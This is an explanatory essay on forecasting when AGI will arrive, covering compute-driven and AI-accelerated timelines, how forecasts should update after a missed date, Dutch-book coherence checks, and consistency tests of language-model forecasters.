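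Davidson says his framework isn't worth using when people can measure what fraction of the work is done and extrapolate, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. For AGI, people can measure progress but don't know how much is needed. The AI Futures Project had this problem when it forecast the automation of coding from the length of task that AI can complete. The group concedes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that nobody knows what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. It therefore added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

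Measured progress can at least test a forecast before its date. *AI 2027* described AI advancing during 2027 from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and it made numerical predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the advance to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They raised the 65% figure to about 75% in July.

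### The argument for a peak around 2030

Some forecasters expect the hazard of AGI to rise until about 2030 and then drop. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, summed this up as "this decade or bust", where "bust" meant only a lower chance per year. The computing used to train the leading systems had been growing more than fourfold a year. Patel argued that this growth couldn't continue past 2030, because developers would run short of chips and electricity, and training would take up too much of the economy's output. Progress would then have to come mainly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy improvements. In an interview for Limitless' *The Scaling Era of AI is Here*, he put the limit at 2028, or 2030 at the latest.

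Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had made a similar argument in March 2025. He expected the main drivers of progress, such as larger models and training them to reason, to keep working until at least 2028. Between then and about 2032, money, power, chips and skilled researchers would become harder to add. If AI couldn't do much of the research itself by then, the yearly chance of AGI would fall substantially.

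The hazard falls here because each year contains fewer trials, whereas under Laplace's rule it falls because the forecaster learns that the problem is hard. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing has a 20% chance of producing AGI. While computing grows fourfold a year, the hazard is about 13% a year. If growth slows to 50% a year, the hazard drops to about 4%, even though the forecaster doesn't think AGI is any harder than before.

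If growth slowed in that way at the end of 2030, a forecaster at the start of 2027 would give AGI a 42% chance of arriving before the slowdown. If it didn't arrive by then, she would have to wait another 18 years, until about 2048, for even odds. Had computing kept growing fourfold, the wait would have been only five years. The full effect would be larger, because the failed trials should also lower her 20%.

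Patel's own forecasts followed this pattern. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does. If that took longer, he thought the world might look relatively normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

### The premises in 2026

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd also finds that the drivers of AI progress he listed in 2025 are all still working, and that his own forecasts were mostly too slow. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it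 reached 94% by September.

Higher revenue postpones the limit but doesn't remove it. The episode notes for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* put total capital spending on AI at more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade, and raise the question of whether the borrowing could set off a debt crisis. Spread over five years, that is about $2 trillion a year, or a little under 2% of world output. Chips also improve, so increasing computing fourfold each year requires roughly tripling annual spending. Two more years of tripling would bring annual spending to about 15% of world output. Developers could train larger models for a while by diverting computing from customers, but they can do that only once.

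Forecasters who expect AGI soon largely accept this premise. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in both training computing and research staff to slow, not counting the effects of AI that does research. The AI Futures Project told a reader that if AI came to look further off, the project's uncertainty would spread over more years, partly because of this slowdown.

At the end of 2026, the weakest premise seems to be that researchers will soon use up the easy improvements to algorithms. Patel himself has changed his mind, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI already does well, where persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields turn up results that people missed. As an example, he relays an argument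 from his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

### If AI speeds up AI research

If AI does more and more of the research, the number of trials per year can keep rising even after growth in computing and staff slows. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data.

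A combined benchmark score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did over the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

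Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If progress stays at that pace, they calculate that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive by the end of 2027. Their other simple methods give dates up to mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much.

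In the earlier arithmetic, the hazard fell by a factor of about 3.4 when growth in computing slowed from fourfold to 50% a year. To offset that, AI would have to multiply the pace of research by about 3.4. This speed-up of 1.7 times is too small, but it may soon grow. Patel cites Anthropic's figures, according to which the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to more than 26% in August.

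One of the two objections in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is that METR studied the automation of AI research, which is only part of the way to AI that beats experts at everything. The rest may require data from other fields, which faster AI research might not provide. In terms of the three-step example, METR saw rapid progress on one step and learned little about the others. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, similarly expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI models within a few years, but doesn't expect this to make the models very different in nature.

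Tadepalli also objects that much of the speed-up probably came from more computing power for experiments. If so, the speed-up depends on one of the resources that Patel expected to run short, and it would weaken just when the AI Futures Project's forecast requires it to grow.

Other forecasters responded to METR's report less strongly than the AI Futures Project did. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says that not having it by the end of 2028 would be surprising but not shocking. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil thinks there is an even chance of full automation by 2040. He and Kokotajlo differ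 mainly on whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computing, which Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of happening within three years.

### Ord's broad forecast

Ord argues for a third position in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought. He says well-informed people disagree so much that nobody should be confident in either an early or a late date. His forecast is for the arrival of AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and would be powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years, and even odds that it arrives by 2038. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years ahead.

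A smooth curve through those figures moves his even-odds date to about 2041 if such AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, and to about 2044 if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. The wait until the even-odds date is about 12 years both in March 2026 and at the end of 2028, and about 13 years at the end of 2030. Someone who shares his forecast should therefore learn little from either miss.

Ord also gives Kokotajlo's March forecast by US presidential term, which put 28% on AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current term, 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after and 24% on later dates. If the current term ended without it, the chance for the next term would become 35/72, or 49%. If that term also passed without it, the chance for the following one would be 13/37, or 35%. These chances correspond to a yearly hazard of about 11% until January 2029, 15% for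 the next four years and 10% for the four after that. So even a leading advocate of early dates expected the hazard to peak around 2030 and then fall, though far less steeply than in the example where growth in computing slowed.

Ord worries that if a widely reported year passes quietly, people will dismiss everyone associated with it. That would be an overreaction to a miss for Kokotajlo's March forecast. Suppose a reader trusted it as much as a sceptic's forecast that gave only a 5% chance of arrival by January 2029. After a miss, she should still put 43% on Kokotajlo's forecast and 57% on the sceptic's. A miss would reduce trust in the November forecast more. If she takes the middle of its range, a 50% chance before 2028, and again starts with equal trust in a sceptic at 5%, she should put only 34% on the AI Futures Project's forecast after a miss at the end of 2027.

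### After a miss in 2028 or 2030

The table sets out what each view implies. The forecasters define the event differently, so the dates aren't strictly comparable.

| View | No arrival by the end of 2028 | No arrival by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress depends on growth in computing, which will soon slow (Patel in 2025) | The hazard stays near its peak for another year or two | The hazard drops sharply, and the further wait could be decades |
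| AI speeds up AI research (AI Futures Project, November 2026) | The hazard is higher in 2029 than in 2028, if the speed-up has kept growing | The hazard is higher still on the same condition, but two misses make the view itself less likely |
| Nobody can know much about the date (Ord) | The even-odds date moves from 2038 to about 2041 | The even-odds date moves to about 2044 |

The second row describes someone who is certain that AI research is self-reinforcing. A forecaster who is unsure also has to consider whether a miss is evidence against that idea. Suppose she gives the idea a 60% probability. She expects AGI by the end of 2028 with 80% probability if the idea is true and 5% if it is false, which gives a 50% chance overall. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, her probability for the idea falls from 60% to 24%.

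Measured progress could reverse that fall or deepen it. Suppose that by the end of 2028 AI is speeding up research much more than it was in 2026, and that, given the miss, she thinks this is six times as likely if AI research feeds on itself as if it doesn't. Her 24% then rises to 65%, and she should expect AGI soon despite the miss. If instead the pace has fallen back to its old level, and she thinks that is six times as likely if AI research doesn't feed on itself, her 24% falls to 5%.

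The most useful measurement is how much computing developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. If AI progress speeds up further AI research, that amount should shrink faster every year, even after growth in computing slows. If Patel was right in 2025, it should shrink more slowly once developers can no longer add computing for experiments as quickly. Such measurements would also narrow Ord's forecast, which is broad because he takes both possibilities seriously. But companies hold most of this data, and Anthropic told METR that it redacted material to avoid helping other developers. If companies keep the data private, outside forecasters will have to rely more on whether AGI has arrived.

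If AI development were deliberately slowed, a missed date would be weak evidence about how hard AGI is, just as the lack of a fusion plant by 1998 was weak evidence against engineers whose plan Congress never funded. Mowshowitz notes that companies or governments may agree to limit the pace of development or pause it, and the AI Futures Project is calling for them to do so.

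## Asking "if not by this date, when?" as a test of coherence

A forecaster's answers about different dates have to agree with one another, and anyone can check today whether they do. Until the 2030s, nobody can score Patel, Kokotajlo or Ord on what they expect to follow if 2030 passes without the event.

### Three answers that have to agree

For any two dates a and b, where a is the earlier,

P(by b) = P(by a) + (1 − P(by a)) × P(by b, given not by a).

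An event that happens by the later date either happens by the earlier date or misses that date and happens in between. Its probability by the later date therefore equals its probability by the earlier date, plus the probability of a miss times the probability that it happens by the later date given a miss. This identity is a rearrangement of the formula for rescaling a forecast after a miss.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 60% chance by the end of 2035. Someone asks what chance she would give it by the end of 2035 if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, and she answers 50%. Her first two forecasts imply a 60% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2030 and a 20% chance that it arrives in 2031–2035, so her answer should be 20/60, or 33%. If she keeps both the 40% and the 50%, her chance by the end of 2035 should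 be 40% + 60% × 50%, or 70%.

At least one of the three answers must be wrong, but the identity doesn't determine which. If she lowers the 50% to 33%, she expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall from about 12% before 2031 to 8% afterwards. If she raises the 60% to 70%, she expects it to stay at 12% or 13% throughout. If she lowers the 40% to 20%, she expects it to rise from 5% to 13%. These are very different views of how AI will develop, and she may not have known which she held until someone asked.

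The check is weak when the forecaster is very confident. If she had given AGI a 95% chance by 2030, the same 17-point mistake in her conditional answer would have changed her forecast for 2035 by less than one point. If she were certain of AGI by 2030, any answer to the conditional question would be consistent with her forecasts.

### A bet she is sure to lose

Suppose she will buy or sell bets at prices that match her probabilities. A bettor makes three trades with her:

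- He buys a bet that pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035, for $0.60.
- He sells her half of a bet that pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, for $0.20.
- He sells her a conditional bet for $0.50. It pays $1 if AGI arrives from 2031 to 2035 and nothing if it arrives later or never. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, he refunds the $0.50.

He takes in $0.70 and pays out $0.60, so he starts with $0.10. He keeps it whatever happens.

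| When AGI arrives | 2035 bet | Half of a 2030 bet | Conditional bet | His total, with the first $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | +$1.00 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 (refund) | $0.10 |
| 2031 to 2035 | +$1.00 | $0 | −$1.00 | $0.10 |
| Later or never | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

His profit is the gap between the 60% she gave for 2035 and the 70% that her other two answers imply. If her 2035 figure were higher than the implied one, he would reverse all three trades.

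A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out a theorem by Bruno de Finetti that a forecaster is safe from Dutch books exactly when some probability distribution fits all her answers. So if her answers allow no Dutch book, no other test of those answers can find a contradiction in them. The test is useful even if nobody bets, because the size of the guaranteed loss measures how badly the answers conflict.

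### The even-odds date after a miss

People often answer "if not by 2030, when?" with a date instead of a probability, and that date can be checked against their original forecast. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030. Half of the remaining 60% is 30%, so if 2030 passes without AGI, her new even-odds date should be the date by which her original forecast reaches 70%. In general, if she gave probability p by the missed date, her new even-odds date should be when her original forecast reaches (1 + p)/2. If she answers "2035" but originally gave only 60% by then, she has made the mistake that the bettor exploited. If her original forecast never reaches 70%, she should answer that AGI will more likely than not never come.

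Forecasting sites seldom need to ask the conditional question, because anyone can work out the answer from forecasts for two dates. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Metaculus forecasters in February 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Manifold runs a separate play-money market for each year, and *Will we get AGI before 2030?* lists these markets with their April 2025 prices. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives prices from June 2026 for a market that pays out if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI.

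| Forecast | By the earlier date | By the later date | Implied chance by the later date, after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 25% by 2029 | 50% by 2033 | 33% |
| Manifold | 61% before 2030 | 74% before 2035 | 33% |
| Manifold | 61% before 2030 | 80% before 2040 | 49% |
| Company announcement | 64% before 2029 | 71% before 2030 | 19% |
| Company announcement | 71% before 2030 | 73% before 2031 | 7% |

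The Metaculus forecast implies that the yearly chance of AGI is at least as high after the predicted date passes without it as before. Manifold's prices imply that the chance is lower afterwards. They give AGI even odds of arriving by late 2028, but if 2030 begins without it, the even-odds date moves to 2040. The yearly chance peaks at 27% in 2028 and averages about 8% from 2030 to 2034. The traders may have been accounting for the expected slowdown in computing, but each market is priced separately, and perhaps few of them worked out what the prices implied together.

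Some of the prices suggest that traders didn't ask this question. Manifold gave AGI a 79% chance before 2038 and a 78% chance before 2039, which is impossible because the later deadline includes the earlier one. It also gave 69% both before 2032 and before 2033, which leaves no chance that AGI arrives during 2032. Such errors can last because a trader who corrects them gains only a percentage point or two and may wait more than a decade to collect.

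Small errors in the prices can also produce large errors in the implied answer. The 7% in the last row of the table comes from a two-point difference between rounded prices. Because of rounding alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%.

### What a coherent answer leaves open

A coherent forecast can be badly wrong. For example, someone can say without contradiction that AGI has no chance of arriving by 2030, 2035 or 2100. Andrews makes the same point about AI systems, which could pass every test of rationality even if the beliefs behind their answers were terrible.

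The conditional answer also reflects every reason the date might pass without AGI, including reasons unrelated to how hard AGI is. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that governments ban advanced AI before it arrives and keep the ban until after 2035. After a miss, her probability of a ban rises from 10% to 17%, because a ban would guarantee a miss. Her 33% for 2031–2035 is therefore a weighted average of no chance under a ban and 40% without one. The 40% is more informative about how hard she thinks AGI is, but a listener has to ask for it separately.

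The identity still holds if she had the ban in mind when she gave her 60% for 2035, but she may not have. The words "if it hasn't arrived by 2030" prompt people to imagine what went wrong, and they may think of a war or a ban they overlooked in their first two answers. If she did this, the contradiction shows that her original forecasts left something out.

The conditional answer also doesn't commit her to a particular belief in 2030, because by then she will have seen how fast AI was improving. Suppose she thinks that, after a miss, there is a one in three chance that progress will look fast. She would then give AGI a 70% chance by 2035. If progress looks slow, she would give it 15%. The weighted average is 33%, which matches her conditional answer. If she announces 70% at the start of 2031, she hasn't contradicted what she said in 2026. She would have been incoherent in 2026 only if she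 had expected her later forecasts to average something other than 33% after a miss.

### Putting conditional questions to people

Conditional questions are easy to word badly. Manifold Markets' *Aging cured by 2040 if AGI by 2030?* had a conditional title, but its rules paid out only if both events happened. A trader pointed out that a true "if" market should be cancelled if there is no AGI by 2030, like the refund in the third bet above. In the running example, the chance that the event doesn't happen by 2030 but does by 2035 is 20%, while the chance that it happens by 2035 if it hasn't by 2030 is 33%. A forecaster who answers "20%" to the conditional question may have coherent beliefs but have misread the question.

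Another approach is to ask only for answers that can't conflict. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked what year they would expect this to happen, if it did. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that most experts expect AGI before 2100 and that their median date is 2050.

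Any pair of answers to those two questions is coherent, but readers can still misinterpret them. Suppose a panellist gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and thinks that, if it comes by then, there is a 50% chance it comes by 2050. Her overall chance by 2050 is 40%, so she does not give AGI even odds of arriving by that date. If 2050 passes without AGI, her chance for the rest of the century should be 40/60, or 67%. Her two answers don't show whether she would have given the same 40% if asked directly about 2050.

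The institute has also asked people what would change their minds about a more distant outcome. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked which events would change each person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and the extinction risk with and without it.

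McCaslin and colleagues ranked questions by how much a forecaster expected the answer to change her estimate, allowing for how likely each answer was. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, their own were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths, scored only about 6% of the maximum, and a popular question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%.

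Forecasts like these have to satisfy a similar identity. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% and the chance of a serious AI incident by 2030 at 10%, and would raise her extinction estimate to 20% if the incident happened. Cases with an incident account for 2 of her 5 percentage points, which leaves 3 points for the 90% of cases without one. If 2030 passes without an incident, she should therefore lower her estimate to 3/90, or about 3.3%. She would contradict herself if she planned to raise her estimate after an incident but keep it at 5% without one.

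The study was small, and the superforecasters had to give very low probabilities quickly. But McCaslin and colleagues propose to return to the forecasters as the questions begin to resolve in 2030 and see whether they update as they said they would, which coherence checks can't test.

### Checking language models without knowing the answers

A tester can ask a language model thousands of related questions, each in a new session so that the model has no record of its earlier answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this as a way to find mistakes when nobody knows the right answer. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if the model forecasts better than any person.

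They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on four kinds of check. One asked for the value in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 of a quantity that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest. Another asked for the probabilities of two events and the probability of each given the other, which have to satisfy Bayes' rule. The table gives the share of cases with what they counted as a strong violation. The last column shows GPT-4's results when it was told to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

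| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% | 3% |
| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Quantities move only in the possible direction | 42% | 16% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities satisfy Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% | 69% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 except on Bayes' rule. The Bayes figures look worse partly because Fluri and colleagues counted any mismatch of more than 4 points as a violation on that check, whereas the probabilities of an event and its opposite had to add up to more than 20 points above or below 100%. The instruction in the last column fixed only the problem it targeted.

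*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to ten checks. Its conditional check requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability that both are true. If P is "no AGI by 2030" and Q is "AGI by 2035", this is the test of the three dates. The forecaster in the running example gives a 60% chance of no AGI by 2030 and, in that case, a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that AGI arrives from 2031 to 2035, but her dated forecasts give 20%.

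Paleka and colleagues measure each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee against a market-maker who starts from the model's probabilities and adjusts prices on a logarithmic scale. Contradictions near 0% or 100% therefore count for more. If a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the guaranteed profit is 0.01, which they set as the threshold for failure. If it gives 89% and 1%, the total is also ten points away from 100%, but the profit is nearly 0.06. The forecaster with the three dates scores about 0.0135, so she would narrowly fail.

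They then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive correlation means more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The table shows results for questions from forecasting sites and questions generated from news articles, along with the failure rate of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time.

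| Check | o1-mini failures, site questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation with Brier score, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The conditional check was among the best guides to accuracy, perhaps because it is hard to pass without reasoning about the questions. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites but fails the conditional check, because it should give 50% × 50%, or 25%, for both events happening. It also fails the test of dates. If it gives 50% by 2030 and 50% by 2035, it assigns no probability to the years between, so when asked how likely the event is by 2035 if it hasn't happened by 2030, it should answer zero, not 50%.

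The correlations come from a small number of related models, and better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. Coherence did add information beyond general ability, since scores on a broad test of knowledge correlated less strongly with accuracy (0.55 and 0.38) than coherence did.

### Models in 2025 and 2026

Whether recent models look coherent depends on how the tester asks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which evaluates models on live prediction-market events, reports that most models get excellent scores on two simple measures of coherence. Both compare the probabilities a model gives to outcomes of a single event, such as two that can't both happen.

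Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found many more contradictions by asking each question in a separate session. They showed 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the last 60 daily returns of a share. They asked for the probability of each of 14 overlapping outcomes for the next day and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38% to two neighbouring ranges of returns but 82% to the two combined.

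The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures. Some of the newer models may have been trained on the actual returns, which could have improved their accuracy scores.

For GPT-OSS-120B, asking about all 14 outcomes in one query removed nearly all of the incoherence. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so chance variation between sessions wasn't the main cause of the incoherence. Irrelevant remarks made its answers less coherent, even a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. Saying that the person's gut feeling was "around 70%" was among the most damaging. Anyone who asks a model about AGI in the middle of a long conversation may therefore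 get numbers that depend on what came before.

They also asked GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. Its guaranteed losses were three to four times as large as for the next day, although the questions' longer, more complicated wording may explain some of the difference. The calculation worked just as well for 2035 as for the next day, because it doesn't require knowing what happened.

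### Training for coherence

If coherent models forecast better, training a model to be coherent might improve its forecasts. Simple attempts have mostly failed. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaced its answers with the nearest consistent set. The new answers were more coherent on the checks the system used, but not reliably on other checks, and they weren't reliably more accurate. There is better evidence that training for accuracy improves coherence. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model only to predict outcomes well and found that its answers also became more coherent.

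A likely explanation is that a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. For the forecaster who gave 40%, 60% and 50%, a purely numerical correction would move all three numbers a little, making good answers worse as well as bad ones better. To do better, the system has to consider her reasons for each answer.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, did this with a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 that could search the news. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as a question about the opposite event or a chain of questions about events that each imply the next. The forecaster answered each one separately. A smaller model, trained on past questions, then read all the answers and their reasoning together and revised the probabilities.

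| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions along chains of events |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile the answers | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction either improved accuracy only a little or reduced it. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The contradictions were useful mainly for showing which forecasts to reconsider. Forecasts for successive deadlines form a chain of the kind Yuan and colleagues used, but their training didn't include conditional questions, so it doesn't directly teach a model to answer "if not by 2030, when?"

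Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times while seeing their own earlier answers. Those answers contain no new information about the question, so the models' probabilities shouldn't drift in any predictable direction. The same principle requires the forecaster's 33% to equal the average of what she expects to believe after a miss. The models' probabilities drifted over about the first five answers, then settled. Further training reduced the drift without making the answers less accurate.

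Coherence can also improve for bad reasons. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) trained models against Dutch books and removed most of the incoherence it targeted, although part of the gain came from a separate training term that rewarded accurate probabilities. The paper also warns that larger models may look more coherent partly because they give more extreme answers. A model that gives every event either 0% or 100% can easily avoid contradictions even if its forecasts are wrong.

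### When the answers are years away

For questions about 2035 or 2050, coherence is one of the few things we can measure now. Early results can be misleading. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 50% chance each of happening by 2030, and four have happened by the end of 2028. The other six can't count as failures until the deadline, so every question settled so far has resolved yes, even though she gave each event a 50% chance. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) examines this problem in a simulation of 100,000 events, with a forecaster who knows every probability exactly. It recommends asking for probabilities over the whole range of dates. Someone could then compare the four early arrivals with the number the forecaster expected by the end of 2028, and could also check her probabilities for different dates against one another.

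Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so that people can compare models before the answers are known. They expect coherence to indicate accuracy over longer periods too, but the evidence comes from questions that resolved within months. Nobody has shown that models with coherent AGI forecasts have more accurate ones. A model's forecasts could follow the rules of probability and still rest on a poor estimate of how hard AGI is.

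A model could also pass the test by calculating one answer from the others, as a person could. If it has already given 40% by 2030 and 60% by 2035 in the same conversation, it can divide the 20% chance of the event happening between those dates by the 60% chance of it not happening by 2030, and answer 33%. This answer is coherent with the first two but adds no information to them, because the model didn't have to consider what it would mean for the event not to have happened by 2030.

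Asking in separate sessions and varying the wording and order of the questions makes this harder. A tester could ask one session for the chance of AGI by 2030, another for the chance by 2035, a third for the chance from 2031 to 2035, and a fourth for the chance by 2035 if 2030 passes without AGI. The model could still invent dated forecasts in the fourth session and calculate from them, but its answer would match the other sessions only if it invented much the same forecasts each time. Matching answers would show that the model has a stable view of the dates, though not necessarily a considered one. The tester could then ask what would most likely explain AGI not arriving by 2030, and check whether the model allowed for that explanation in its original forecast for 2035.
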